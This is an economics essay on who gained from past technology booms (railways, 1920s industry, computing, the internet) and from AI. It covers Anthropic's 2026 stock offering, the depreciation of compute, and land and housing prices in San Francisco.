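Investors in the earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, went on to earn more than the market return, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who has studied both booms. They did so even though they had committed more than 8 percent of a year's national income to new lines and cost overruns doubled the bill. Newcomers who bought into a railway boom could do well if customers came and rivals did not build too many competing lines.

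The largest investors in Victorian companies were rentiers, men who lived on investment income and had no occupation. They were presumably older than most workers, but occupation is a poor guide to age. Charlotte Brontë, who was 33 in 1849, and her sisters put most of a small inheritance into a railway, and she lost heavily on it. Inexperience explains little of the losses. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2012) find that few investors were naive and that company insiders did no better than other experienced investors.

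### Electricity and cars in the 1920s

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) quotes figures from The Economist showing that American share prices, adjusted for inflation, fell by 80 percent in the three years after their 1929 peak. The Dow Jones index did not return to its peak until 1954. But because shares paid high dividends in the 1930s and consumer prices fell, someone who bought at the peak and reinvested every dividend had recovered their purchasing power by about the end of 1936, shortly before another crash.

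Companies that joined the stock market in the 1920s did well in the long run. In *Technology and the Stock Market*, Jovanovic (2000) groups American companies by the decade they joined the market and totals each group's value in 1998. The 1920s group was worth nearly $1.5 trillion, almost as much as the 1970s group, although investors had put nearly four times as much money into the market in the 1970s. Jovanovic also finds that the overpricing of 1929 was mostly in older companies, not in the new electrical and car-age businesses.

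New companies therefore did better than incumbents, but this does not show which generation profited. Someone aged 25 in 1929 would have been 94 in 1998, and most of the shares had changed hands by then. Few Americans of any age owned shares in 1929, when stockbrokers had about 1.5 million customers in a country of some 120 million people, so the new technology affected most families through their jobs and the things they bought.

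### Computing, where the old companies fell first

In computing, the crash came before the boom, the reverse of the usual order. American listed companies were worth 113 percent of GDP in 1968 but only 45 percent in 1974, and they stayed near that level for ten years. By 1996 they were worth 132 percent. Jovanovic reports that companies already listed in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Even assuming they made up the entire market in 1981, they were worth at most about 62 percent of GDP in 1996, little more than half the 1968 ratio.

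Greenwood and Jovanovic, in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, explain this by the fact that new technologies often come from lone entrepreneurs or small private companies. A new technology developed this way adds nothing to the value of the stock market until the company lists its shares or a listed company buys it. Microsoft, for example, did not list until 1986. Meanwhile, investors lower the value of large listed companies that they expect to cling to old methods. This is the displacement risk described in the previous section, with the gains coming about ten years after the losses.

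Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, turn the idea into a model. New capital destroys the value of old capital only after a delay, but the price of old capital falls as soon as investors foresee this. In an earlier version, they list three assumptions the argument needs: investors foresaw the computer revolution by early 1973, existing companies resisted it, and the threat of a takeover was too weak to force them to change until the mid-1980s.

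Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The shares that fell furthest in 1973 and 1974 belonged to industries that relied heavily on information technology. Households also spent more while their shares lost value, as they would if they expected to be richer later. Shares in companies that used a lot of oil fell no further than others, which counts against the obvious rival explanation, the oil crisis of 1973. Jovanovic adds that expensive oil should have hurt current profits more than distant ones, and so raised share prices relative to profits. Instead, the price of the S&P 500 fell from 19.5 times yearly earnings to 7.5 times in two years.

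The first assumption is still hard to accept, because investors would have had to guess the importance of Intel's second computer chip, which the company had only just developed by late 1972. Inflation and interest rates were also rising, and a higher discount rate lowers the price of distant profits regardless of changes in technology. But new companies later succeeded, whatever caused the crash. People who retired on a portfolio of large companies in 1974 had to sell at low prices, while those who began saving that year could buy cheaply for a decade and then own shares through the boom.

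### The internet, and why prices rise and then fall

The Nasdaq rose from 752 at the end of 1994 to 5,049 in March 2000, then fell to 1,114 in October 2002. It did not regain its peak until April 2015. Someone who had owned the index since the end of 1994 was still up 48 percent at the 2002 low, or about 22 percent after inflation. People who owned shares before the boom therefore gained even if they didn't sell near the peak, while people who bought late lost money.

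But young people seldom buy all their shares on one day. Suppose a saver put the same amount into the Nasdaq at the end of every year from 2000 to 2014. When someone who bought at the peak broke even in April 2015, this saver would have had about 2.2 times what they had paid in, before dividends and fees. A crash early in a working life helps people who keep their jobs and keep buying shares.

Pástor and Veronesi explain the rise and fall without assuming that investors are foolish. When a new technology appears, nobody knows whether it will raise productivity, so businesses try it on a small scale. At that stage, its failure would hurt few people and investors can offset the risk by owning other assets, so they accept a fairly low return and pay high prices. Encouraging results then raise expected profits, and prices climb further.

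Those same results make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once that happens, a disappointment would hurt everyone at once, so owning other companies would offer little protection. Investors demand a higher return for this risk, which pushes share prices down, most of all for the new companies.

In the previous section's invented example, a share with a $4 dividend growing by 1 percent a year costs $100 at a discount rate of 5 percent. Good news raises the expected dividend to $6 and the price to $150. If wide adoption then pushes the discount rate up to 8 percent, the price falls to $86, even though profits are 50 percent higher than at the start.

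Nobody in the model expects this fall, because at each stage the technology might still fail to spread. The rise and fall look like a bubble afterwards partly because historians study the technologies that succeeded.

The internet years match the theory in several ways. The indexes of new and old companies both hit bottom in 2002. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's sensitivity to the overall market doubled and its volatility tripled. American productivity growth then sped up. Pástor and Veronesi find a similar pattern in American railroad shares, which fell more than others before and during 1857, soon after the railroads began to expand west of the Mississippi.

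British railways fit this explanation less well. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, built a daily index of share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence that wider adoption had raised the discount rate. Campbell compares railway shares with others and doubts that a bubble caused the rise and fall in prices.

If prices fell because investors wanted a higher return, people who started saving after the crash earned that return, while earlier buyers had taken a fair gamble and lost. If buyers at the peak were instead too optimistic, their losses were gains for whoever sold to them. Some of those sellers were hedge funds, which invest mainly for wealthy clients and institutions. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, show that these funds bought heavily into technology shares during the boom and cut their holdings of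 particular shares before those shares fell in price.

### What inventors, shareholders and customers kept

Share prices reflect only a small part of what a new technology is worth. A company that invents a cheaper way to make something keeps the whole saving as profit if nobody can copy it, but once competitors catch up, the price falls and customers get the saving. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) uses data on productivity, prices and profits to measure how the gains from innovation were divided in American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. It estimates that producers kept about 2.2 percent of the total value as extra profit and nearly all the rest went to customers.

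Outside shareholders receive only part of those profits. In *Left Behind*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018) model an economy in which inventors, including founders, early employees, venture capitalists and executives as well as engineers, own new ideas and sell them to companies. They estimate that inventors keep 77 percent of a new project's value and owners of listed shares get the other 23 percent. The margin of error includes almost any split, and the estimate rests mainly on average share returns, which are noisy.

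Together, the two estimates imply that producers would keep roughly $2.20 of every $100 that an innovation is worth to society. Inventors would get about $1.70 of that and outside shareholders about 50 cents. Customers would get the other $97.80 over many years, which favours the young.

Whether shareholders gain also depends on the type of innovation. In Kogan and colleagues' model, improvements that make all existing equipment more productive raise share prices. Other improvements work only if a company buys new equipment. A canal company, for example, had to buy new equipment to use railways. Old equipment then loses value, and companies cut dividends to pay for the new kind. Total financial wealth falls at first, while output and wages gradually rise. Shareholders lose and young workers gain, the opposite of what people fear from AI. But this result depends on the new equipment needing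 workers to run it.

To test the model, Kogan and colleagues value each new patent by how much the company's shares rise when it receives the patent. In years when the value of new patents grew relative to the stock market, the market tended to do badly, with a correlation of −0.50. Part of this correlation is mechanical, because a falling market by itself raises the ratio of patent value to market value, and over three years the correlation almost disappears, at −0.09. They have firmer evidence that most inequality in wealth, income and consumption is between people of the same cohort, so a boom that enriches a few founders can widen the gap among the young more than the gap between young and old.

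### Young investors at the peak and after the crash

Robin Greenwood and Stefan Nagel's *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (2009) compares the holdings of American mutual funds run by younger and older managers during the internet boom, allowing for each fund's investment style. Around the peak, the younger managers held a larger proportion of their funds in technology shares. They had bought more as prices rose and they sold as prices fell, which older managers did not do. Customers had also invested heavily in the younger managers' funds shortly before the peak.

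Those customers, who could be of any age, bore the losses, so this is evidence about how inexperienced people invest, not about which age group lost money. It still makes it less likely that young people would get ahead in an AI boom by spotting the winners early.

Crashes can also keep young people out of the market afterwards. *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2009) calculates the share returns each American household has lived through since its head was born, giving recent years more weight. It then tests whether these returns predict who owns shares in the Survey of Consumer Finances from the 1960s onwards, after accounting for age, income, wealth and survey year. According to *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (Gorman, 2009), someone at the 90th percentile of experienced returns is about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than someone at the 10th. This is a large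 difference, because only 28.5 percent of Americans owned shares over the period.

A crash discourages young people most from owning shares because they have lived through fewer other years of returns. American shares lost 36 percent after inflation in 2008, about 44 points worse than their long-run average. For a 30-year-old, that year made up 6.7 percent of the weighted average of returns they had lived through, so it lowered that average by about 3 points. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that this would cut share ownership at that age by about 6 percentage points, from only 20 percent. The effect on the same person would shrink to about 3.4 points by age 40 and 1.5 points by age 60. For someone already 60 at the time of the crash, the initial cut would be half as large as for the 30-year-old. They caution that these estimates hold everything else equal, including share prices, which would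 fall if many people stayed out of the market.

Young savers have been unlucky in their timing. Few young households owned shares in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, and many therefore missed the start of the computing boom. Many young households owned shares in the late 1990s, when prices were close to their peak. The saver who kept buying the Nasdaq through two crashes was therefore not typical. Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions may since have made young people's share ownership depend less on recent returns.

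### When profits outran pay in industrial Britain

Most workers in these booms owned no shares, so their gains depended on how quickly pay followed productivity. The longest delay may have been in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, estimates that between 1800 and 1840 output per worker rose by 37 percent and the rate of profit doubled, while real wages stagnated. For a worker born in 1780, that stagnation lasted from age 20 to age 60.

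In Allen's account, new technology increased the demand for capital, which was scarce, so its owners earned more. They saved much of their profit and used it to build more factories and machines. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to meet the demand, and wages then grew as fast as productivity. This requires capital and labour to be gross complements, so that more machines make workers more valuable. The first generation of workers gained little, and owners' saving made their grandchildren better paid, which is the reverse of the order in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model.

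Other historians doubt that profits grew at workers' expense. Gregory Clark's figures for building workers show faster wage growth than the ones Allen uses. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages roughly kept up with productivity when adjusted for the prices of what workers produced, but their buying power grew more slowly because the things workers bought became relatively more expensive. Crafts attributes slow wage growth mainly to slow technical progress. If Crafts is right, British owners did not take most of the gains for forty years, so the period is not a precedent for that happening with AI.

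### How AI could differ

In the 1970s computing developed largely outside the stock market, whereas Google, Meta and other large listed companies are building AI themselves. People who already own an index fund may therefore get more of the gains than the shareholders of 1968 did, unless private companies win the AI business.

AI may also spread faster than personal computers did. About half of American households owned one by 2000, nearly thirty years after the first microprocessors, the chips that made these computers possible. A person who left school in 1972 had time to learn to use computers, earn a higher wage and buy shares in computer companies. If AI brought as much change in ten years, many of today's 25-year-olds would still have small savings at the end of that decade.

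Transformative AI differs from past technologies most in how much labour it could replace. Railways needed drivers, porters and clerks, car factories needed assembly workers, and computers needed people to program and use them. Customers received most of the value of past innovations, but most customers paid with wages. Transformative AI could make goods far cheaper, yet people without shares or well-paid work might still be unable to buy many of them. It could also remove young people's main advantage in a crash, which is that they still have pay to invest. The saver who more than doubled their money in the Nasdaq could do so only because they were still investing from their pay at the end of 2002 and 2008, when shares were cheapest.

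## Private AI companies and computing power

People who still have wages to invest can buy only assets that are for sale to them. The public could not buy shares in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, until 19 November 2026. By then the venture capital firm Notable Capital, which invests clients' money in young private companies, had made about 15 times its money on shares it bought in March 2025 (Le Fil IA, *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic*, 2026).

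The table shows Anthropic's value through its private funding rounds and first two weeks of trading. The March 2025 value comes from *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The other private values come from the company's announcements: Anthropic (2025) for September, Anthropic for February and Anthropic (2026) for May. The first-day prices are from ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) and the later ones from 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026).

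| Date | Event | Price per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private round | about $5.50 | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | Private round | – | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Private round | – | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Private round | – | $965 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | Price set for the public offering | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | Trading opens | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
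| 19 November | First day's close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| 25 November | Lowest price | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 3 December | Close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion |

(The March 2025 share price follows from Notable's 15-fold gain. The last two values assume the same number of shares as on the first day. All the values since the offering include staff options and other rights to shares, which is why some newspapers printed lower ones.)

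Anthropic's share price rose by about $115.50 between March 2025 and 3 December 2026, and two thirds of that rise came before the public offering. Many hedge funds got no shares at the offering price of $83 and paid $111.50 when trading opened (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). By then, 92 percent of the rise had happened. Those buyers were down by a third within a week, but were 9 percent ahead on 3 December. The price swings this much partly because few shares trade freely, as the offering sold only about 6 percent of the company's shares.

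Early investors were also paid for taking a risk. Bessemer Venture Partners warned in an April 2024 internal memo that it could lose everything it invested, and several of Notable's clients hesitated over the size of its investment. The table leaves out investors in AI companies that failed.

### Who held the shares, and how old they are

| Holder | Value at $83 a share | What they paid |
|---|---|---|
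| Amazon | $161 billion, plus $128 billion if it converts its remaining notes | About $18 billion |
| Google | $147 billion | About $33 billion |
| Seven co-founders | About $20 billion each | Founders' shares |
| Staff | About $235 billion | $2.91 a share on average for options; the rest came as pay |
| Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed | About $25 billion each | Menlo made more than 10 times its money |

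The Amazon and Google figures are from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026), and the staff figures are based on Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026). Amazon's notes are loans from 2023 and 2024 that it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

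Anthropic's founders and staff are the best evidence that private AI wealth can go to the young. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is 43, and most of the staff are probably younger. The company had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, yet their options and shares are worth about 2 percent of everything owned by American households headed by someone under 40. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, although the pledges are not legally binding.

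The public can invest in private AI companies indirectly through Amazon and Google, since anyone with an American index fund owns a little of both. Together, the two companies had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion at the offer price. If their shares are distributed across generations like other household shares, baby boomers receive nearly seven dollars of that gain for every dollar that goes to millennials. Giving everyone access to private companies would therefore leave most of young people's disadvantage in place.

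Other holders are harder to assign to an age group. Menlo's profits go largely to foundations and university endowments, which may spend them on people not yet born. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, whose cost is shared by working teachers and the province, invested in the September 2025 round. A good investment can lower what younger people pay into the plan. State funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi also bought shares. The largest of these, Singapore's GIC, owns about 1 percent of Anthropic and plans to stay invested, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

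### Why companies stay private

Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. They give the usual explanation, that intangible assets such as software, data and know-how have become more important. An unfinished AI model is harder for an outsider to judge than a fleet of lorries, and the company can't publish the details without helping its rivals. Small investors can't send experts to inspect the model, as large investors can, so they offer less for the shares and the company has less reason to sell to them.

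Trammell and Patel expect this to continue. They add that listing becomes less attractive as wealth becomes more concentrated, because small savers then have little money to invest. AI could also counter this trend by making intangible assets easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool.

The cost of compute doesn't necessarily force AI companies onto the stock market, because private investors can also supply very large sums. Anthropic had raised $141 billion privately before its public offering, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the offering and a private sale alongside it raised $119.5 billion, and that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was still private in December, with a target valuation of $1.25 trillion.

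New private companies at least ensure that some of the biggest new fortunes go to people who aren't heirs to old ones. Trammell and Patel think this turnover would end if AI systems became the entrepreneurs, because people would own those systems and could pass them on to their heirs.

### Opening retirement accounts to private companies

American companies can sell private shares freely only to "accredited" investors. According to the guide *Pre-IPO Private Market Access*, a person generally qualifies with an income above $200,000 a year ($300,000 with a spouse) or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. The wealth test favours older people, since far more families in their fifties than in their thirties have that much.

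Mutual funds, which are open to savers of any wealth, can hold a limited amount of private shares, and the fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price both invested in Anthropic before it listed. The US government has been trying to give ordinary savers more access to private assets. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Labor Department to make it easier for 401(k) plans to offer funds that contain them. Employers were already allowed to offer such funds but feared lawsuits over the funds' high fees and uncertain prices. In 2026 the department proposed a rule on how employers could choose these funds with less legal risk. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, also dropped its long-standing practice of keeping ordinary investors out of funds with more than 15 percent of their money in private funds.

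Access to private AI companies would have helped a typical young saver only slightly. If a 30-year-old had $8,000 in a 401(k) in March 2025, with a tenth of it in a private fund that had put a twentieth of its money into Anthropic, the saver's $40 stake would have grown to $600 by the offering, before fees. Someone who invested in the last private round would have gained much less, because Anthropic's value rose by only about 55 percent between that round and the offering, and some of that increase was new investors' money.

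Small savers could also buy from insiders at high prices. A private fund has no daily market price, so its manager estimates one, and a saver who joins when the estimate is too high overpays the people who leave. In Anthropic's offering, existing shareholders received only about $2 billion of the $93.5 billion that the public paid, and the seven founders received nearly all of that $2 billion. These figures do not support the investment researcher David Trainer's description of the sale as a "cashout for Wall Street", though insiders may sell far more later.

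Even after an AI company goes public, some savers still buy its shares late. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) reports that Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq 100, so savers in funds that track this index will soon be among the late buyers.

### Who owns the chips and who pays for them

Anthropic rents much of its compute from owners including Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so compute, like the stakes in Anthropic, belongs largely to the shareholders of big companies. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that leases that have yet to begin account for $417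 billion.

About $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due within a year of September 2026, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Revenue had grown by 45 percent in three months, so the company can afford the payments if growth continues. It also has over $200 billion in cash after the offering.

Chip suppliers also help their customers pay. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans towards the rent and bought about $1 billion of its shares. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as its chip deliveries reached set milestones. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, these suppliers could lose sales, loans and investments at the same time. A retired person with an index fund owns shares in several of them, so the fund offers less protection than the number of companies in it suggests.

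### A chip that loses half its rental value every two years

Newer chips do more work for the same money, so customers pay less and less to rent old ones. Suppose a chip earns $10,000 in rent, after running costs, in its first year, and this income then halves every two years, a fall of about 29 percent a year. The formula for share prices also works here, with a growth rate of minus 29 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the chip is worth 10,000/(0.05 + 0.293), or about $29,200.

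| Years after purchase | Rental income over the next year | Value of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $29,200 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $14,600 |
| 4 | $2,500 | $7,300 |
| 6 | $1,250 | $3,600 |
| 10 | $310 | $900 |

A $29,200 chip that brings in $10,000 in its first year, or 34 percent of its price, also loses about $8,500 of its value that year. An owner who wants to stay as rich as before has to spend $8,500 of the income on new chips and can live on the remaining $1,500, or 5 percent of the price. A 65-year-old who spends all the income instead has a chip worth $900 at 75. A field that cost the same and brought in $1,500 a year would still be worth $29,200.

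Buying compute first therefore does not let older people keep it from the young. Someone who is 25 today will be able to buy into a new generation of chips at 35, when today's chips will be almost worthless. The advantage lasts only for shareholders of companies that reinvest for them and keep finding investments that earn more than 5 percent.

The two-year halving is an assumption, and companies disagree about how fast chips lose value. In 2025 Amazon cut the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half. A company that spreads a chip's cost evenly over six years still has it on the books at two thirds of its price after two years, when in the example it is worth half. If chips do lose value that fast, this accounting overstates profits in the early years. But customers keep renting old chips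 when new ones are hard to get, which can slow the loss of value.

Lenders face the same uncertainty. If a bank lent 80 percent of the chip's price, to be repaid evenly over five years, the borrower would still owe $14,000 after two years, when the chip would be worth $14,600. If the chip lost value slightly faster, the borrower would owe more than it was worth. Pension funds and insurers buy much of the long-term debt of large companies, so part of any such loss would fall on older people.

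### Shortages and lasting profits

Chip owners can still receive a windfall. If demand for AI suddenly doubled rental income for two years, until factories caught up, the chip in the example would gain about $15,900, or 55 percent of its value. The field would gain only 9 percent if its income doubled for two years, because most of its value comes from income further in the future. A temporary shortage raises the value of a short-lived asset by a larger percentage, but it enriches only the people who own chips when it starts. Later buyers bid up the price of chips until they can expect only a normal return, one just high enough to attract investment, and the extra profit goes to the chipmakers.

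Chipmakers can keep their high profits for as long as rivals cannot build more factories. A few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix supply nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and all three invested in Anthropic's May funding round. But high profits also attract money for expansion. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion on the stock market in July 2026.

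Cloud companies may keep their control over customers longer than their control over hardware. In the first nine months of 2026, 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through marketplaces run by cloud companies like Amazon and Google, which keep a fee on each sale.

AI models could be the most valuable scarce input or one of the least valuable. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, up from 68 cents a year earlier. After other costs, its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, so a valuation of $1.5 trillion depends on profits it has yet to make. If competitors keep matching its models, customers will get most of the benefit, as they did with past inventions. But Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, according to Mowshowitz, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that process let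 the leading company keep pulling further ahead, excess profits could last for decades, and much of them would go to people who bought in the early private rounds, or to their heirs.

Data centres also need sites with building permission and a strong electricity grid connection. A new power line or substation can take longer to build than a chip takes to lose half its value, so whoever controls a connected site can charge more through successive generations of chips.

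## Land and housing

The supply of residential land, like that of well-connected data-centre sites, is hard to increase. Residential land also matters to more people than AI shares do, because most older Americans own few shares but many own a home, and every young person needs somewhere to live.

### Why only land keeps its gains

The price of a house covers the building and the land it stands on. Suppose a house sells for $400,000, where rebuilding it today would cost $200,000 and the land is worth the other $200,000. If more people then want houses and the price rises to $500,000, a builder who can still buy a similar site for $200,000 makes an extra $100,000 on each house, so builders quickly start building more.

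New houses bring the price back to $400,000 if sites are plentiful, but if sites are scarce, builders outbid each other until a site costs $300,000. The land is then worth 50 percent more, although the house price has risen by only 25 percent, to $500,000. A building is worth only what it costs to replace, so any lasting rise in the house price beyond building costs is a rise in the value of the land. Strict limits on building permission have the same effect as a shortage of land, because the right to build comes with the site.

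Knoll, Schularick and Steger, in *No Price Like Home*, apply this split to 14 rich countries, with records that go back to 1870 for some of them. Their formula is:

House price = B × (land price)^α × (construction cost)^(1 − α)

Here B is a constant and α is land's share of a home's value, assumed to be one half. Between 1950 and 2012, the average house price rose 3.3-fold after inflation and construction costs rose 1.5-fold, which implies that land prices rose about 7.5-fold. Land therefore accounts for 0.5 × ln(7.5)/ln(3.3), or 84 percent, of the increase. For any α between 0.25 and 0.75, land's contribution is between 76 and 92 percent. By country, it ranges from 73 percent in the United Kingdom to 96 percent in Finland, with the United States at 89 percent.

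The land price in this calculation is the part of the house price that construction costs don't explain, so unmeasured improvements in the houses would count as land. As a check, Knoll and colleagues compare their estimates with recorded land prices in four countries and find that the two follow nearly the same path.

Land prices do not always rise with incomes. In the longer series, real house prices in the 1960s were on average not much higher than before the First World War, although people had become much richer. A likely reason is that trains, trams and cars brought cheap land within reach of the cities. More recently, Japan's house prices fell significantly over the two decades to 2012.

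### Housing in the capital share

More expensive housing also changes how national income is divided between workers and owners. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, studies private-sector income after depreciation in the G7 countries from 1948 to 2010. On average, housing's share of that income rose from roughly 3 percent to nearly 10 percent. The share going to owners of all other capital fell until the 1970s, then recovered to slightly below its starting level.

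Three of the seven countries have data from the start:

| Percent of net private income | Housing, 1950s | Housing, 2000s | Other capital, 1950s | Other capital, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.3 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| France | 3.6 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 18.0 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 | 7.3 | 27.2 | 23.4 |

Rognlie's explanation is that land became scarcer and homes more expensive to build, so people had less housing than they otherwise would have. But they cut back proportionally less than the price rose, so total spending on housing went up. Housing and other goods therefore behave like gross complements.

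Much of this income is imputed rent, which national accounts count as capital income as if homeowners paid rent to themselves. Rognlie accepts that this rent includes some return to the owners' own work on their homes, so its level may be too high, but doubts that this explains a threefold rise. The data end in 2010, before American profits jumped in 2020 and 2021, so they do not show that housing still accounts for the whole increase.

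### Who gains when homes become dearer

As with shares, a higher price helps people who will sell more than they buy and hurts those who will buy more than they sell. In this invented example, every home rises in price by 25 percent:

| Person | Plan | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retired owner who downsizes | Sells an $800,000 house, buys a $400,000 flat | +$100,000 |
| Retired owner who stays | Leaves an $800,000 house to heirs | Nothing to spend, but the heirs receive $200,000 more |
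| Owner aged 35 who needs more room | Sells a $400,000 flat, buys an $800,000 house | −$100,000 |
| First-time buyer | Buys a $400,000 flat | −$100,000 |
| Tenant | Rents for $24,000 a year | −$6,000 a year, if rents rise as much |

The two younger buyers may recover some of their loss if they downsize in old age. The retired owner who stays can borrow against the house, but the owner or the heirs must repay the loan. Unlike the tenant, this owner is protected from higher rents.

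A higher price also delays the purchase. A 20 percent deposit on the flat rises from $80,000 to $100,000. Someone who saves $8,000 a year then needs twelve and a half years instead of ten, unless their parents help.

Taxes can keep older owners from selling. In California, Proposition 13 limits the yearly increase in a homeowner's property tax to 2 percent for as long as they stay, and an owner who sells can face a combined tax of 37.1 percent on the gain. La Vie Zine's *San Francisco Housing Forecast* (2026) quotes a broker, Ken DeLeon, as saying that "grandma" pays about a tenth of the property tax a new owner would. Clients of DeLeon's who had built their house 48 years earlier sold it for $9.6 million and owed about $3 million in tax on the gain. Owners in this position have good reason to stay in houses too large for them, which leaves fewer houses for sale and raises the prices young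 families pay.

Housing matters less to the division between generations in Germany. Rognlie notes that Germany has the lowest home ownership rate in the G7, and housing earned only 3.4 percent of net private income there in the 2000s. Real house prices there have grown by 0.4 percent a year since 1870, the slowest growth among the 14 countries that Knoll and colleagues study. A German who never bought a home has therefore missed a much smaller gain than an Australian who never bought one, because prices rose most in Australia.

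### How many young people own a home

In 2024, 37 percent of Americans under 35 owned their home by the usual measure, but only 22 percent did by a new measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Hembre, Horowitz and Xu (2026), in *New homeownership measure puts people first*, explain that the usual rate counts homes instead of people. It is the share of homes headed by someone under 35 that have an owner living in them, but only a third of adults under 35 head a household. Like the Fed's wealth survey, the usual rate leaves out student dormitories and counts young people who live with their parents as part of the parents' household.

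The new measure divides the number of adult owners by the number of adults. It counts the head of an owner-occupied household as an owner, along with any spouse or partner. About one third of young adults head a household, and 37 percent of those own their home, so roughly 12 in every 100 young adults are household heads who own. The other 10 included in the 22 percent figure are partners of an owner. Some of them may have no legal claim to the home, so 22 percent may overstate ownership.

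For all ages, the homeownership rate is 53 percent rather than 65 percent under the new measure. Lichtenberg reports that about 9 percent of American adults live in a home their parents own.

Home ownership is low among the young partly because most people buy later in life, so changes in the rate at a given age are better evidence of a gap between generations. Among 25-year-olds, ownership fell from 20 percent in 2006 to 12 percent in 2015 and had recovered only to 14 percent by 2024. Among people over 70, it rose by 5 percentage points from 2006 to 2024. Measuring from 2006 exaggerates the decline among the young, because that year was near the top of a housing boom in which banks lent very freely.

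Hembre and colleagues also find that the two measures differ most where housing is expensive. The gap is 18.9 percentage points in Hawaii and 3.9 in North Dakota, where 10 percent of young adults live with a parent, compared with 30 percent nationally. High housing costs probably keep many young people in their parents' homes, although family customs also differ between states.

### AI money in San Francisco

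Land prices could boom because AI can multiply almost everything except land. Korinek points out that prices can't all fall relative to one another. If computers, robots and human labour become cheaper, other things become relatively more expensive, and housing, energy and food could be among them. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the most valuable input in the economy because it was the only one people couldn't make more of.

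San Francisco, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, is an early test case. By August 2026 its house prices were growing at their fastest pace in nearly a decade, and the median home sold for $1.7 million, almost four times the national median, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'A million dollars over asking'* (2026). Buyers paid entirely in cash for about a third of the homes sold in the Bay Area that spring. Over the same year, prices fell in most large American metropolitan areas (Williams, 2026, *Home prices fall in most major US cities as housing market cools*). The property site Realtor.com forecasts that prices will rise 8.6 percent in the San Francisco area in 2027 and 1.2 percent nationally.

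La Vie Zine's *AI wealth is already changing San Francisco's housing market* (2026) reports that the median buyer in the three counties with the most AI companies now makes a down payment of 25 percent, up from 20 or 21 percent in 2020 to 2022. Down payments stayed at 20 percent in nearby counties with fewer AI employers, which suggests that the increase came from AI and tech wealth rather than a general change in lending. The extra 5 percentage points come to more than $60,000 on a typical Bay Area home.

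The evidence on rents is less consistent. The rental marketplace Zumper found that rents for one- and two-bedroom flats in the city rose by 23 and 26 percent in a year, while another measure put the rise in the median asking rent at 6.3 percent. Tenants are clearly worse off, but these figures are too far apart to show by how much.

Many of the new buyers are young, including Anthropic staff in their early thirties. When they buy from someone who has owned a house for forty years, part of their AI wealth passes to an older generation. Young people who don't own shares in AI companies face the same prices. One 34-year-old who moved to the city for a biotech job had planned to rent briefly and then buy, but now cannot afford even a better rental.

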